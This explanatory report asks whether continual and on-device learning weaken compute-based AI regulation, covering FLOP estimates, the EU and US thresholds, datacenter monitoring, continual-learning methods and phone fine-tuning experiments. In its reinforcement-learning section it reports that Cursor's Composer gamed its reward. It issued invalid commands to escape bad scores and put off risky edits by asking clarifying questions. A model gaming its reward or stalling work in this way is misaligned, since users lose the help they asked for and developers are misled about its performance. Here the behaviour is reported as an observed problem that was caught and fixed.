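# Does continual on-device learning undermine compute-based AI regulation?

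## What does compute-based regulation assume about how AI is built?

Compute-based AI regulation uses the amount of computation that went into building an AI model to decide whether the model deserves official attention. "Compute" here means the additions and multiplications that a computer performs while a model learns from data. When the first legal compute threshold was set in 2023, the most capable models came from a few companies. They trained each model in a large datacenter, often at a cost of tens of millions of dollars, and then released it as a finished product. Rules for models built this way can be fairly simple. Regulators count the computation, monitor the datacenters where it happens, and have someone test the model before its public release.

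With on-device continual learning, a phone, robot or personal computer would keep updating its copy of the model on the data it handles, long after the developer released the model. Training would then be spread across many devices, with no end date.

Continual on-device learning combines two separate changes. The model keeps learning after release, and it runs on hardware the developer doesn't control. Either can happen without the other. A company could update a model every night on its own servers and still log and test every version, while a phone can run a model that never changes. The harder case for a regulator is a model that keeps learning on hardware the developer doesn't control.

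### Training, weights and inference

A modern AI model is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations that turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output. The numbers inside those calculations are called weights, or parameters, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. Everything the model has learned is stored in its weights, so two models with the same design but different weights can behave very differently.

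Training sets a model's weights. For a language model, the computer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. It calculates the error by comparing each prediction with the real token. Then it works backwards through the network to find whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and moves the weight a little in that direction. After trillions of tokens, these small corrections produce a model that can write code or summarise a contract.

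Developers call this first and largest stage pre-training. They usually follow it with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. Fine-tuning typically needs far less compute, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities.

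Inference means running the trained model to get outputs. It uses only the forward half of the training process, so the weights normally stay as the developer released them, however many questions the model answers. A single answer uses far less compute than a training run, but popular services produce so many answers that most AI compute already went to inference in 2024, as Sastry and colleagues point out.

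### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens total compute to the distance a car has travelled, so chip speed corresponds to the car's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an NVIDIA A100, a datacenter chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that speed for a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

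For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate of the total:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. The forward pass takes two, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about four, because it calculates how the error depends on the weight and also how it depends on the signal that reached the weight. Inference uses only the forward pass, so it takes two operations per parameter per token.

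The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) adopt this formula for dense models, which use all their weights on every token, and apply it to several small ones. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens took an estimated 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. A smaller model, with only 600 million parameters, took more, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

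Leading developers rarely publish the figures for their largest models, so a frontier-scale example has to be illustrative. Take a model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP

The Commission also accepts a second, hardware-based method, which multiplies the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that peak actually achieved. The same formula can be used to work out the hardware and time needed for 6 × 10^25 FLOP. An NVIDIA H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and the Commission's own example assumes that a training run achieves half of the peak. At that rate, the run would take about 3,800 years on one chip or about ten weeks on a cluster of 20,000. Amazon had announced a machine of that size by early 2024, and Sastry and colleagues calculate that it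 would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. At $1.80 per chip-hour, a rental price that Heim and Koessler call rather optimistic, the run would cost about $60 million.

Generating a 1,000-token reply with the same model takes about 10^15 FLOP, so the developer could serve about 60 billion such replies before inference used as much compute as training.

Compute estimates are inexact, and the rules allow for that. The European Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin. It counts low-precision operations the same as high-precision ones and excludes compute used for safety tests or failed experiments.

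### Why regulators settled on compute

Three technical inputs go into an AI model: data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone who has a copy can make another, while compute depends on machines. Sastry and colleagues base their case for regulating compute on four of its properties.

Compute is detectable because a frontier training cluster holds tens of thousands of chips, fills an industrial building and can use as much electricity as tens of thousands of American households. The study cites an estimate that only around 140 datacenters above 100 megawatts existed in 2023.

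Compute is also excludable. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, which is not possible with a published algorithm.

Compute can be measured because officials can count chips, and each chip has a known speed, memory and bandwidth. Talent, by comparison, is very hard to measure.

Compute also comes from a concentrated supply chain. When the study appeared, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and relied on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produced. NVIDIA had more than 90% of the market for datacenter GPUs, the processors that do most AI training.

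These properties make compute governable, but governing it would be of little use if compute did not track what models can do. The argument that it does rests on scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as its developer adds parameters, data and compute. Developers have acted on this pattern, and the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010 and grew by a factor of about 350 million in 13 years.

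Proponents of this case acknowledge its limits. Someone could hide a datacenter underground or inside another industrial site. Satellite images also show only the building, so a regulator needs the owner's cooperation to learn whether the machines inside are training a model or hosting web pages, and this raises privacy problems.

### Compute thresholds

The first of the three main tools is the compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply.

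The best-known compute threshold is in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The illustrative model above used six times that amount, so its provider would have to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act on 8 July but left the threshold unchanged, and the consolidated text of 27 July on the European Commission's *Article 51* page still gives 10^25. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the Commission's research centre, had recommended raising it to 10^26. They thought the existing threshold caught too many older models,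 and that a threshold works best when it singles out the 10 to 20 most advanced.

The EU uses a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. That status brings lighter duties, mostly about documentation and copyright.

The first compute threshold in the United States came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order on taking office, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes. California and New York have since passed their own laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Both reportedly set the threshold at 10^26 operations. New York's reportedly takes effect only in January 2027, which would leave California's as the only one of the two in force in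 December 2026. These details are worth checking against the statutes.

Heim and Koessler argue that compute thresholds should serve as an "initial filter", and much of the disagreement over thresholds comes from missing this modest purpose. Training compute correlates with a model's prediction error, which correlates with capabilities, which in turn correlate with risk. Each of these links is loose, so compute is only a very crude proxy for risk. The filter separates the few models that might cause large-scale harm from the great majority that almost certainly will not. Closer examination of those few, mainly through capability tests and risk assessments, then determines which safeguards the developer needs. A few precautions, such as securing the weights, can apply from the start and be dropped if they prove unnecessary.

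Other regulators also use thresholds as a first filter. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with 45 million or more monthly users, although crossing that number does not in itself make a platform dangerous. Similarly, one risky model below a compute threshold does not refute the threshold, but it would count against the threshold if it started to miss a large share of the models that matter.

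Other measures fall short mainly because they come too late. Capability tests are a better guide to risk, but they are expensive and can't be run until there is a model to test. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, because they have to plan before booking tens of thousands of chips. EU law relies on these early estimates. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the compute threshold, and the Commission expects providers to make the estimate before the main pre-training run starts. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise attributes the popularity of thresholds mainly to how easily they identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

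Compute-based regulation assumes that nearly all the compute that matters is used early, in one large planned run. Heim and Koessler state this assumption openly when they argue that a regulator can know a model's training compute before release because training "will be completed at that time". They would count only pre-training. Fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest case they know of outside a small robotics model. They also consider it impractical to measure again after every round of fine-tuning, which other companies often carry out. They acknowledge that their count misses later improvements, which can raise a model's capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, but the recital that explains the count still refers to work done "prior to deployment".

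Erben and colleagues already see this assumption weakening. They describe the boundary between training and deployment as "rapidly dissolving" and expect continuous training to make a separate training run harder to define. Their examples include models that reason at length before they answer and models that learn from their own output. Developers do most of this computing in datacenters they own or rent, so the problem so far concerns when learning happens rather than where it happens.

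### Monitoring datacenters and chips

When a threshold relies on developers' own reports, regulators need a way to catch those who under-report. The second tool, monitoring large computing sites and the chips inside them, is meant to do that.

The revoked US order included an early version, which required companies to report any cluster in a single datacenter with a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations per second and fast internal networking. A cluster running continuously at exactly that speed would reach the order's model threshold of 10^26 total operations in under 12 days. The order also provided for American cloud companies to identify foreign customers who rented enough compute to train a model above that threshold.

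Sastry and colleagues discuss further measures, such as an international registry of AI chips and methods for checking what a cluster is doing without exposing the customer's data. For the EU, Erben and colleagues suggest a database of known large clusters, whose owners would be the obvious suspects if someone carried out an undeclared training run. They also propose that providers report their compute using both the formula and the hardware method, to reveal any mismatch. They add that it is unclear whether the AI Act provides the legal authority to obtain cloud companies' records.

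All of this assumes that the computing power used to build AI is concentrated in a few places. Monitoring is practical because there are few sites to watch, few cloud companies to question and few chip makers to trace shipments from. It covers other computers, such as phones and home computers, poorly, and its advocates mostly want it that way, with good reason. Sastry and colleagues use "AI chips" to mean high-end datacenter chips, and the first safeguard they recommend is to exclude small-scale computing from control altogether, largely to protect privacy. The US export controls they describe also made exceptions for consumer-grade chips, such as those for gaming.

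### Testing before release

The third tool is pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model for dangerous abilities and behaviour before the public can use it. Testers might check whether the model can help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. In the scheme Heim and Koessler describe, the compute threshold only narrows the field to a manageable number of models, and the evaluations are then used to judge how risky those models are.

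Such tests assume that the model people use will be the same as the model that was tested. This holds quite well for an ordinary release, since the weights that people download or reach through a website are the ones the testers had. Developers also issue updated versions. Heim and Koessler would let them rely on the original model's evaluation for minor variations, with new tests at intervals or when a new family of models appears. That is reasonable as long as the developer makes the variations and there are few of them. EU law also requires providers of the most capable models to keep assessing risks after release.

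### Where people expected learning to happen

Both the threshold and the monitoring depend on the prediction that training will stay in datacenters. Two works state that prediction clearly enough to examine.

In a footnote, Sastry and colleagues expect a great deal of inference to run on "edge" hardware, such as the chips in smartphones. They do not expect those chips to be suited to training or running the most powerful models, which need many processors with very fast links between them. The ten-week run on 20,000 H100s gives an idea of why. The footnote doesn't address whether a phone could make small, useful changes to a modest model that someone else has already trained, a task that takes vastly less arithmetic.

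The other, older forecast comes from Hwang (2018), who looked in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* at the specialised chips then coming onto the market. They used less energy and responded faster than general-purpose processors, so he expected inference to spread from datacenters to cameras, cars and phones. But most of them were poorly suited to training, which needed more numerical precision and memory bandwidth than they offered. He concluded that training would remain in "a relatively smaller number of central facilities".

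Hwang worried that under this arrangement, models on devices would be too hard to change. If a manufacturer had wired a flawed model into a chip, it might have to replace the chip to fix the flaw, and he thought this would push companies and regulators to check models more thoroughly before release. Continual learning on the device would create the opposite problem, because the model would change too easily after those checks.

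He thought progress in either federated learning or one-shot learning could change the pattern by bringing training to the devices as well. In federated learning, many devices train on their own data and share only the resulting updates to a common model. One-shot learning aims to teach a model something from very few examples, and so with very little computation.

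## How can a model keep learning after release, and do any leading models do so?

One-shot learning, which Hwang thought might bring training to devices, arrived within two years but involved no further training. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, recounts how OpenAI's GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a language model could pick up a new task from the text a user typed. An AI product can therefore seem to learn from its users while its weights stay fixed. The memory features in today's products mostly work this way.

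### Learning without changing the weights

The simplest place to keep new information is the context window, the text a model can take into account at once. Several models have windows of one to two million tokens, and two million is enough for about 25 novels. A user can paste in a manual and the model will follow it, but the model loses access to the manual when the session ends.

Software around the model can keep information for longer. Anthropic's Claude stores details from earlier chats in a separate database and looks them up as needed. ChatGPT and Gemini use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches an outside collection, such as the web, and adds what it finds to the context window. Coding agents write notes in text files and read them in the next session. An agent can also save a small program it has written and run it again later, which adds to its tools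 without changing its weights.

These additions can last for months and change what a product does. They are also fairly easy to inspect, because a person can open a notes file, read it and delete a line. A weight update is harder to inspect because it may change millions of numbers slightly, and there is no simple way to tell from them what the model has learned.

Companies update the weights of commercial models on servers and then release a new version. Google's Vertex AI platform, for example, lets business customers fine-tune Gemini models. Praising or correcting an answer during an ordinary chat does not itself change the model's weights.

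### Catastrophic forgetting

Developers have a good reason to keep the weights fixed. When a neural network trains on something new, it can abruptly lose earlier abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. They first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer reports some evidence that it affects larger language models more. A model can also lose the refusals it learned in safety training.

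A model with two weights is enough to show how this happens. Suppose it predicts how many minutes late a bus will be:

delay = a × weekday + b × rain

Each input is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Training on rainy weekdays, when the bus is 10 minutes late, has set a = 5 and b = 5. During a dry spell that follows, the weekday bus is only 2 minutes late. The model predicts 5, so training lowers a to 2. Training doesn't change b, because the rain input is 0 and b didn't contribute to the error. The next time it rains on a weekday, the model predicts 2 + 5 = 7 minutes, although it used to correctly predict 10.

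The model could have been right on both kinds of day with a = 2 and b = 8, but nothing in the dry-weather data pushed b towards 8. A language model uses the same weights for many abilities, so training it on a company's contracts can change weights that it also needs for arithmetic.

Limited capacity makes forgetting worse. *Nested Learning* (2025), a Google paper, calls forgetting "a natural consequence of compression", since a network with a fixed capacity has to lose some information to store more.

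Developers can keep a model from forgetting by retraining it on the old material along with the new. But this is too expensive to do often, as Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Need Sleep*, so researchers have looked for cheaper methods.

### Adapters

A popular one leaves the released weights alone. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the base model and trains a small set of extra weights, the adapter, on top of it. A layer of a neural network stores its weights as a grid of numbers, W. LoRA adds the product of two narrow grids, B and A:

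W′ = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, together they hold 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many as W, and training changes only the weights in A and B. According to Transformer, an adapter for a whole model needs about as much memory as a short phone video. Removing the adapter restores the base model exactly.

Their small size also limits adapters. They can teach a model a house style or a list of product names, but not larger changes in skill. They also don't fully prevent forgetting. An adapter affects the model's answers on every subject while it is attached, and one that keeps training on new material can overwrite what it learned earlier. Behrouz and colleagues include LoRA among the methods that often lead to catastrophic forgetting when updates are repeated. Adapters are still the easiest form of learning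 to imagine on a phone, although each training step must also run through the whole frozen model.

### Replay and sleep

Replay counters forgetting by mixing old examples with new ones. In the bus model, training would alternate between dry and rainy weekdays. Training on a dry day sets a to 2, which leaves an error of 3 minutes on rainy days. Training on a rainy day splits the correction equally between the two weights, raising a from 2 to 3.5 and b from 5 to 6.5. The next dry day brings a back to 2, and the error on rainy days falls to 1.5 minutes. Each further round halves that error again, and the weights approach a = 2 and b = 8.

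AI companies already mix old data with new when they update models centrally. Doing this on a phone is harder because the phone would need a good sample of the original training data, which developers seldom share.

One way round this is to have the model produce its own training material. Behrouz and colleagues at Google Research and Cornell propose that a language model alternate between a wake phase, in which it handles new input, and a sleep phase, in which it receives little or none. During sleep, the system first switches on some unused parameters and trains the enlarged model to reproduce what the smaller one had learned, so that new knowledge can be stored without displacing the old. The model then "dreams" by generating synthetic examples and training on them, concentrating on what it learned recently.

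The researchers tested this on taking in new facts, learning from a few examples, understanding long texts and continual learning. They report that sleep helped and that letting the model grow was important. Growth is harder to support on a small device, though, because a model that keeps adding parameters needs more and more memory.

### Reinforcement learning from users

In everyday use there is often no correct answer to train on, but the user keeps or discards what the model produced. Reinforcement learning (RL) can use that choice as feedback. It scores each attempt and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In online RL, the attempts come from the model's current use instead of a fixed set of old examples.

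The closest thing to a deployed model that keeps learning is Composer, a coding model from the AI coding company Cursor. Cursor described its method in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, explains how the company releases a new version of the model as often as every five hours.

In each cycle, software on the user's side first records how people respond to the current version. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions, turns the responses into rewards and calculates a change to all of the model's weights. It then tests whether anything has become significantly worse, and releases the new version if the results are good. The short cycle matters because training works best when the data come from the same version that is being trained.

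Cursor measured the gains for Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users. The model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and users waited 10.3% less. These are modest improvements to a model that already worked, and much smaller changes than learning a new job would be.

Composer also learned things that Cursor did not want. The training system threw out any example in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer began to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad score. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed through its monitoring that the rate of edits was falling, and changed the reward. Such a pattern would be much harder to spot in one person's sessions.

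All of this learning happens in datacenters. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* describes how Composer starts from an open-source model and is trained on distributed computing supplied by Fireworks, an infrastructure company. Users' computers send in reactions and get back answers. Cursor or its suppliers control the hardware on which Composer keeps learning, and someone can test each version or hold it back.

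The same method would be hard to use on a phone. Jackson and colleagues found users' reactions so noisy that they needed large batches of them to make progress, and a phone's owner would supply very few.

### Test-time training

Cursor still separates use from training, though only by a few hours. With test-time training, a model updates some of its weights while it processes its input.

Google's Titans design, first published in December 2024, attaches a small memory network to a larger model whose weights stay frozen. As text comes in, the memory network tries to recall what goes with each piece, and its error serves as a measure of surprise. Surprising text causes a bigger change to its weights. In simplified form, the update is:

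new M = (1 − α) × old M − θ × g

M stands for the memory network's weights and g for the gradient, which gives the direction in which the error rises fastest. θ sets how strongly the network learns, and α sets how quickly it forgets. The full version also carries over some surprise from earlier text, so the memory stores what follows a surprising event as well as the event itself.

The largest Titans model had 760 million parameters and trained on 30 billion tokens. After fine-tuning, one version scored above 90% on a test that scatters the relevant facts through a million tokens of text. That is a good result for such a small model, but learning on the job takes more than the recall and simple reasoning this test measures.

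*Nested Learning* extends the idea from one memory to several. Its model, Hope, has blocks of weights that update at different rates. A fast block might add up its corrections over 10 tokens before it changes, and a slow one over 1,000. New information reaches the fast blocks first, while the slow ones retain older knowledge.

Hope models had between 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters and beat standard language models on several benchmarks. In one experiment, researchers gave a model material on two rare languages, first Manchu and then Kalamang. With ordinary in-context learning, the model lost its ability in Manchu after it was given the Kalamang material. A version with memory that updated at three different speeds kept nearly all of that ability.

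Behrouz and colleagues acknowledge that Hope only postpones forgetting, because it keeps storing new knowledge in the same fixed capacity. Google did not test whether Hope could learn new skills in real-world settings, and the roboticist Chris Paxton called it "far from use on anything more than toy tasks".

NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory* describes a simpler approach, end-to-end test-time training, in which the model continues its pre-training in small updates on the text it is reading. The developer prepares the model for this through meta-learning, performing such updates during training to find starting weights that will give good predictions once updated.

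NVIDIA's model had 3 billion parameters and trained on 164 billion tokens. With 128,000 tokens of context, it predicted text slightly better than a standard model and ran 2.7 times as fast. With 2 million tokens, it ran 35 times as fast. But the meta-learning phase of its training is 3.4 times slower than normal pre-training on short texts. NVIDIA saw no sign that the gains would stop with scale, but this test was small. By the formula C ≈ 6PD, standard training at this size takes about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a three-thousandth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

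NVIDIA built its method to handle long texts efficiently, a somewhat different goal from lasting learning. Each new context starts from the prepared weights unless the operator saves the changed ones. Saving them would turn test-time training into continual learning and bring back the risk that the model forgets what it learned earlier over months of use.

### Where the leading models stand in December 2026

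The leading models still appear to keep their weights fixed between releases. *The sleep framework*, a Google Research post of 27 October 2026 by Behrouz and his colleague Vahab Mirrokni, describes language models as "largely static" once deployed and presents sleep as research. *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, a Globes article from August 2026, describes the same limit in the smartest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies may have gone further with models they haven't released.

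The Globes article is mainly about a possible exception from Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the company that former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024. SSI had yet to release a product, but its first model would reportedly update its weights in real time while reading a document.

There is little evidence that SSI has built a model that keeps learning after release. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), traces the story to three people. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm a16z, which has invested in SSI, wrote that he had access to the most important new model of the year, but didn't name it. The commentator Andrew Curran passed on what he called unverified rumours that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning. Gavin Baker, another SSI investor, had said that the company planned to release its first model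 in August. None of the three both named SSI and described how its model learns. SSI does not seem to have publicly released a model by early December.

Some people at Anthropic had expected faster progress. In August 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that it has been.

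Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning was no breakthrough and probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". To learn as people do, he said, a system would have to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was facing and learn from it without overwriting what it had learned before. Current methods still depend on people to prepare the data. Behrouz, the lead author of the Nested Learning paper, also doubted that his results were enough.

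Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more confident about one part of this, catastrophic forgetting. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. He and Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Even if forgetting is curable, a system would still need a way to determine which of its experiences are worth learning from, and Cursor's trouble with rewards suggests that this is hard too.

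Others think weight updates may be unnecessary. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects that companies can keep scaling their systems and get something "indistinguishable from how humans do it". Notes can also hold a lot of information. An assistant that sets aside half of a million-token window for notes and adds 2,000 tokens each working day will take about a year to fill the space, and it can shorten old notes or move them to a database.

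The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. He imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone. Each tries once and leaves notes for the next. However good the notes become, he argues, no student will play well on the first attempt. NVIDIA takes a middle position, in which notes remain useful for details while the weights store the understanding a model acquires.

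Both sides have a point, because they are thinking of different things a model might learn. A client's billing rules fit easily into a notes file, and much office work depends on that kind of knowledge. Physical skills and professional judgement are harder to write down. If Lambert is right about most commercially valuable work, companies will have less reason to risk changing weights after release, and one of the assumptions behind compute-based regulation will hold for longer.

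### The cost of personal weights

If weight updates become routine, cost will influence where they happen. Patel's argument for central learning rests on batching, or processing many users' requests together. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from its memory, but it can use each weight it reads for many requests. An H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, and at peak speed it can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. In a common format, each weight takes up two bytes, and each token needs two operations per weight, so the chip has to process about 295 requests at once to run at peak speed. Sparse models, which use only some of their weights for each token, need larger batches. Patel roughly estimates that one of them, DeepSeek V3, needs a batch of more than 2,400 requests.

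Batching only works if those users share the same weights. A fully personal version would have only one user, and Patel estimates that running it could be over 100 times less efficient as a result. A large company with its own version could avoid most of this loss, because its staff and agents might send thousands of requests at once. Adapters also largely avoid it, since a server can run one base model for everyone and apply each user's small adapter separately.

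Central learning also draws on more data. A company that learns from all its users gets a better model, which attracts more users. Patel expects AI companies to subsidise customers who let the model train on their sessions, and perhaps to withhold the best models from those who refuse.

The batching argument is weaker for devices. A phone serves one person whichever model it runs, so it has no batching savings to lose, and a personalised model costs no more to run on it than a standard one of the same size. Patel's calculation is an argument against running personal weights in a datacenter. It could even be a reason for people who want personal weights to run them on their own hardware, which they have already paid for.

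Privacy, speed and offline use also favour local learning. Messages and health records need not leave the device. A robot can adjust its grip without waiting for a server, even on a farm with no signal. The privacy gain is partial, because a model that has trained on someone's messages may repeat them to other people who use the device. A frozen model with a local notes file offers most of the same benefits. The case for changing the weights is strongest for skills that are hard to put into words, such as how firmly a robot should hold an unfamiliar tool.

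## How much can phones, small devices and neuromorphic chips learn today?

A robot that adjusts its own grip has to train a model as well as run one, and training demands much more of the hardware. In 2026 a high-end phone can train a personal adapter for a 3-billion-parameter language model in a few hours, but it can't come close to training such a model from scratch. Brain-inspired chips can learn with very little energy, but the best-documented example trains a network thousands of times smaller than that language model.

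### Why training takes more memory than inference

A device that only runs a model needs memory for the weights and some working space. It can discard most of a layer's results once the next layer has used them.

Each layer of a deep network produces signals called activations. During training, the device has to store them until the backward pass reaches that layer because, as the bus example showed, correcting a weight requires both the error and the signal that reached the weight. Longer texts produce more activations.

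Each weight in training also has a gradient, a number that gives the direction and strength of its correction. The optimizer, which uses gradients to update the weights, usually stores running averages of each gradient and of its square, which let it take smaller steps where gradients are large or erratic. Full fine-tuning therefore usually stores four numbers per weight, counting the weight itself, in addition to activations.

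The table gives a rough memory budget for a model with 3 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning uses two bytes per number. The adapter has 15 million weights, about as many as Song and Tang (2025) trained on a model of this size in *Memory-Efficient Backpropagation for Fine-Tuning LLMs on Resource-Constrained Mobile Devices*. The frozen base model under it takes up 4 bits per weight, plus a few shared scaling numbers.

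| | Full fine-tuning | Adapter on a compressed base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's weights | 6 GB | 1.7 GB |
| Adapter's weights | none | 0.03 GB |
| Gradients | 6 GB | 0.03 GB |
| Optimizer's running averages | 12 GB | 0.06 GB |
| Total before activations | 24 GB | about 1.8 GB |

Many developers keep the running averages at four bytes each, which raises the total for full fine-tuning to 36 GB. An iPhone 17 Pro has 12 GB of memory, and its operating system shuts down any app that uses more than about 6 GB, according to *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann, 2026). The phone therefore can't fully fine-tune this model, but training the adapter leaves about 4 GB for activations.

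Training quickly fills the available memory. Tenison, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Efficiency Is Not Memory Efficiency*, criticise the common assumption that a method with few trainable weights must also need little memory. Phone measurements by Geyko and colleagues support this criticism. When they trained an adapter on texts of 32 tokens, the app's memory use peaked at 2.3 GB. With 256 tokens it peaked at 4.7 GB, and with 512 the phone shut the app down.

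The app avoided this problem with gradient checkpointing, storing activations only at the start of each block of layers and recalculating the others when needed. Training on texts of 1,024 tokens then fitted into 4.1 GB of memory, but the recalculation made it 15 to 23% slower.

Training an adapter instead of the full model saves less arithmetic than memory. Full training takes six operations per weight per token. Adapter training skips about two of them, because the phone doesn't calculate corrections for the frozen weights. But the phone still has to carry the error back through those weights to reach the adapter's earlier layers, so about four operations remain, or six if it recalculates activations. Before they improved the software, Geyko and colleagues found that the frozen model took up about 96% of each training step and the adapter 4%.

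### From microcontrollers to phones

Neural networks have learned on much smaller hardware than a phone. Song and Tang cite 2022 work by Lin and colleagues, who fine-tuned a small convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, on devices with as little as 256 KB of working memory. They compressed the network's numbers, updated only some of its weights, and designed the software and learning method together.

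256 KB of memory holds about 260,000 weights at one byte each. The compressed language model in the table is more than 6,000 times too large to fit. A sensor with this much memory might learn a useful but very narrow skill, such as recognizing the normal vibration of the pump it monitors.

On phones, memory was still the main obstacle in 2024. An earlier system called PocketLLM needed 6.5 GB to fine-tune a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Instead of calculating gradients with a backward pass, it made small random changes to the weights and checked how they affected the error, which in principle takes little more memory than inference. But these random changes give little information, so learning is slow. In Song and Tang's tests, models trained this way for 100,000 steps still did worse than models trained with ordinary gradients for 1,000 steps.

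Song and Tang, who work at Apple, kept the backward pass and reduced memory use in other ways. Their app leaves the compressed base model in the phone's storage, loads each part only when a calculation needs it, and writes the activations needed for the backward pass to storage. On an iPhone 15 Pro Max, they trained an adapter for a 3-billion-parameter model using 662 MB of memory. A 4-billion-parameter model took just over 1 GB.

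These savings make training slower. Each step on the 3-billion-parameter model used 256 tokens and took 18 seconds, so 1,000 steps would take about five hours even if the phone didn't slow down as it warmed up. Song and Tang timed the steps on the phone but used a server to test how well the models learned, so they did not do a complete training run on the phone. *MobileFineTuner* (2025), which presents a software framework for fine-tuning language models on phones, identifies energy as the main constraint besides memory, and energy matters most over a long run.

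### A complete run on an iPhone

Geyko and colleagues carried out such runs in 2026 with SmolLM3-3B, an open model, and product reviews by five people, who had each written between 405 and 987. The model had to learn to predict the rating, from 1 to 5, that each person would give. The app went through each person's reviews three times and trained only a small adapter.

Training on 405 reviews took 1 hour and 44 minutes on battery power and used 47% of a charge. When training on 987 reviews, the phone started fully charged and shut down a little over halfway through. Time and energy use were very consistent, at about 0.011 seconds and 0.04 joules per token, so an app could predict before training whether the battery would last.

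Heat mattered as much as the battery. A cold phone processed 166 tokens per second, but within about half an hour the operating system had slowed the chip to roughly half that speed to prevent overheating. Pausing after each step and training in bursts both cooled the phone, but each second of pause saved only about half a second of computing time, so continuous training still finished sooner.

The adapters improved the model's scores on a personalisation benchmark, even when the prompt already included relevant examples from the person's history, and they did as well as adapters trained on a server. In a separate server test with 100 users, the model with personal adapters was 48.8% accurate at predicting the tag a user would give a film. That is about 13 percentage points better than the same model without them, calculated from the shares of the gain that the paper reports for smaller adapters.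 People's film histories were much shorter, with a median of 36 entries, and the phone could train on one history in about three minutes.

But the phone only added one person's preferences to a model that could already rate reviews. Geyko and colleagues had first trained a shared adapter on many users' records and merged it into the base model. That stage needs data no single phone has, and they suggest doing it once on a server.

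The amount of computation was tiny by the standards of AI development. The run on 405 reviews processed 640,000 tokens. At four operations per weight per token, that is about 8 × 10^15 FLOP, roughly what the 500-billion-parameter model from the first section would use to write eight 1,000-token replies.

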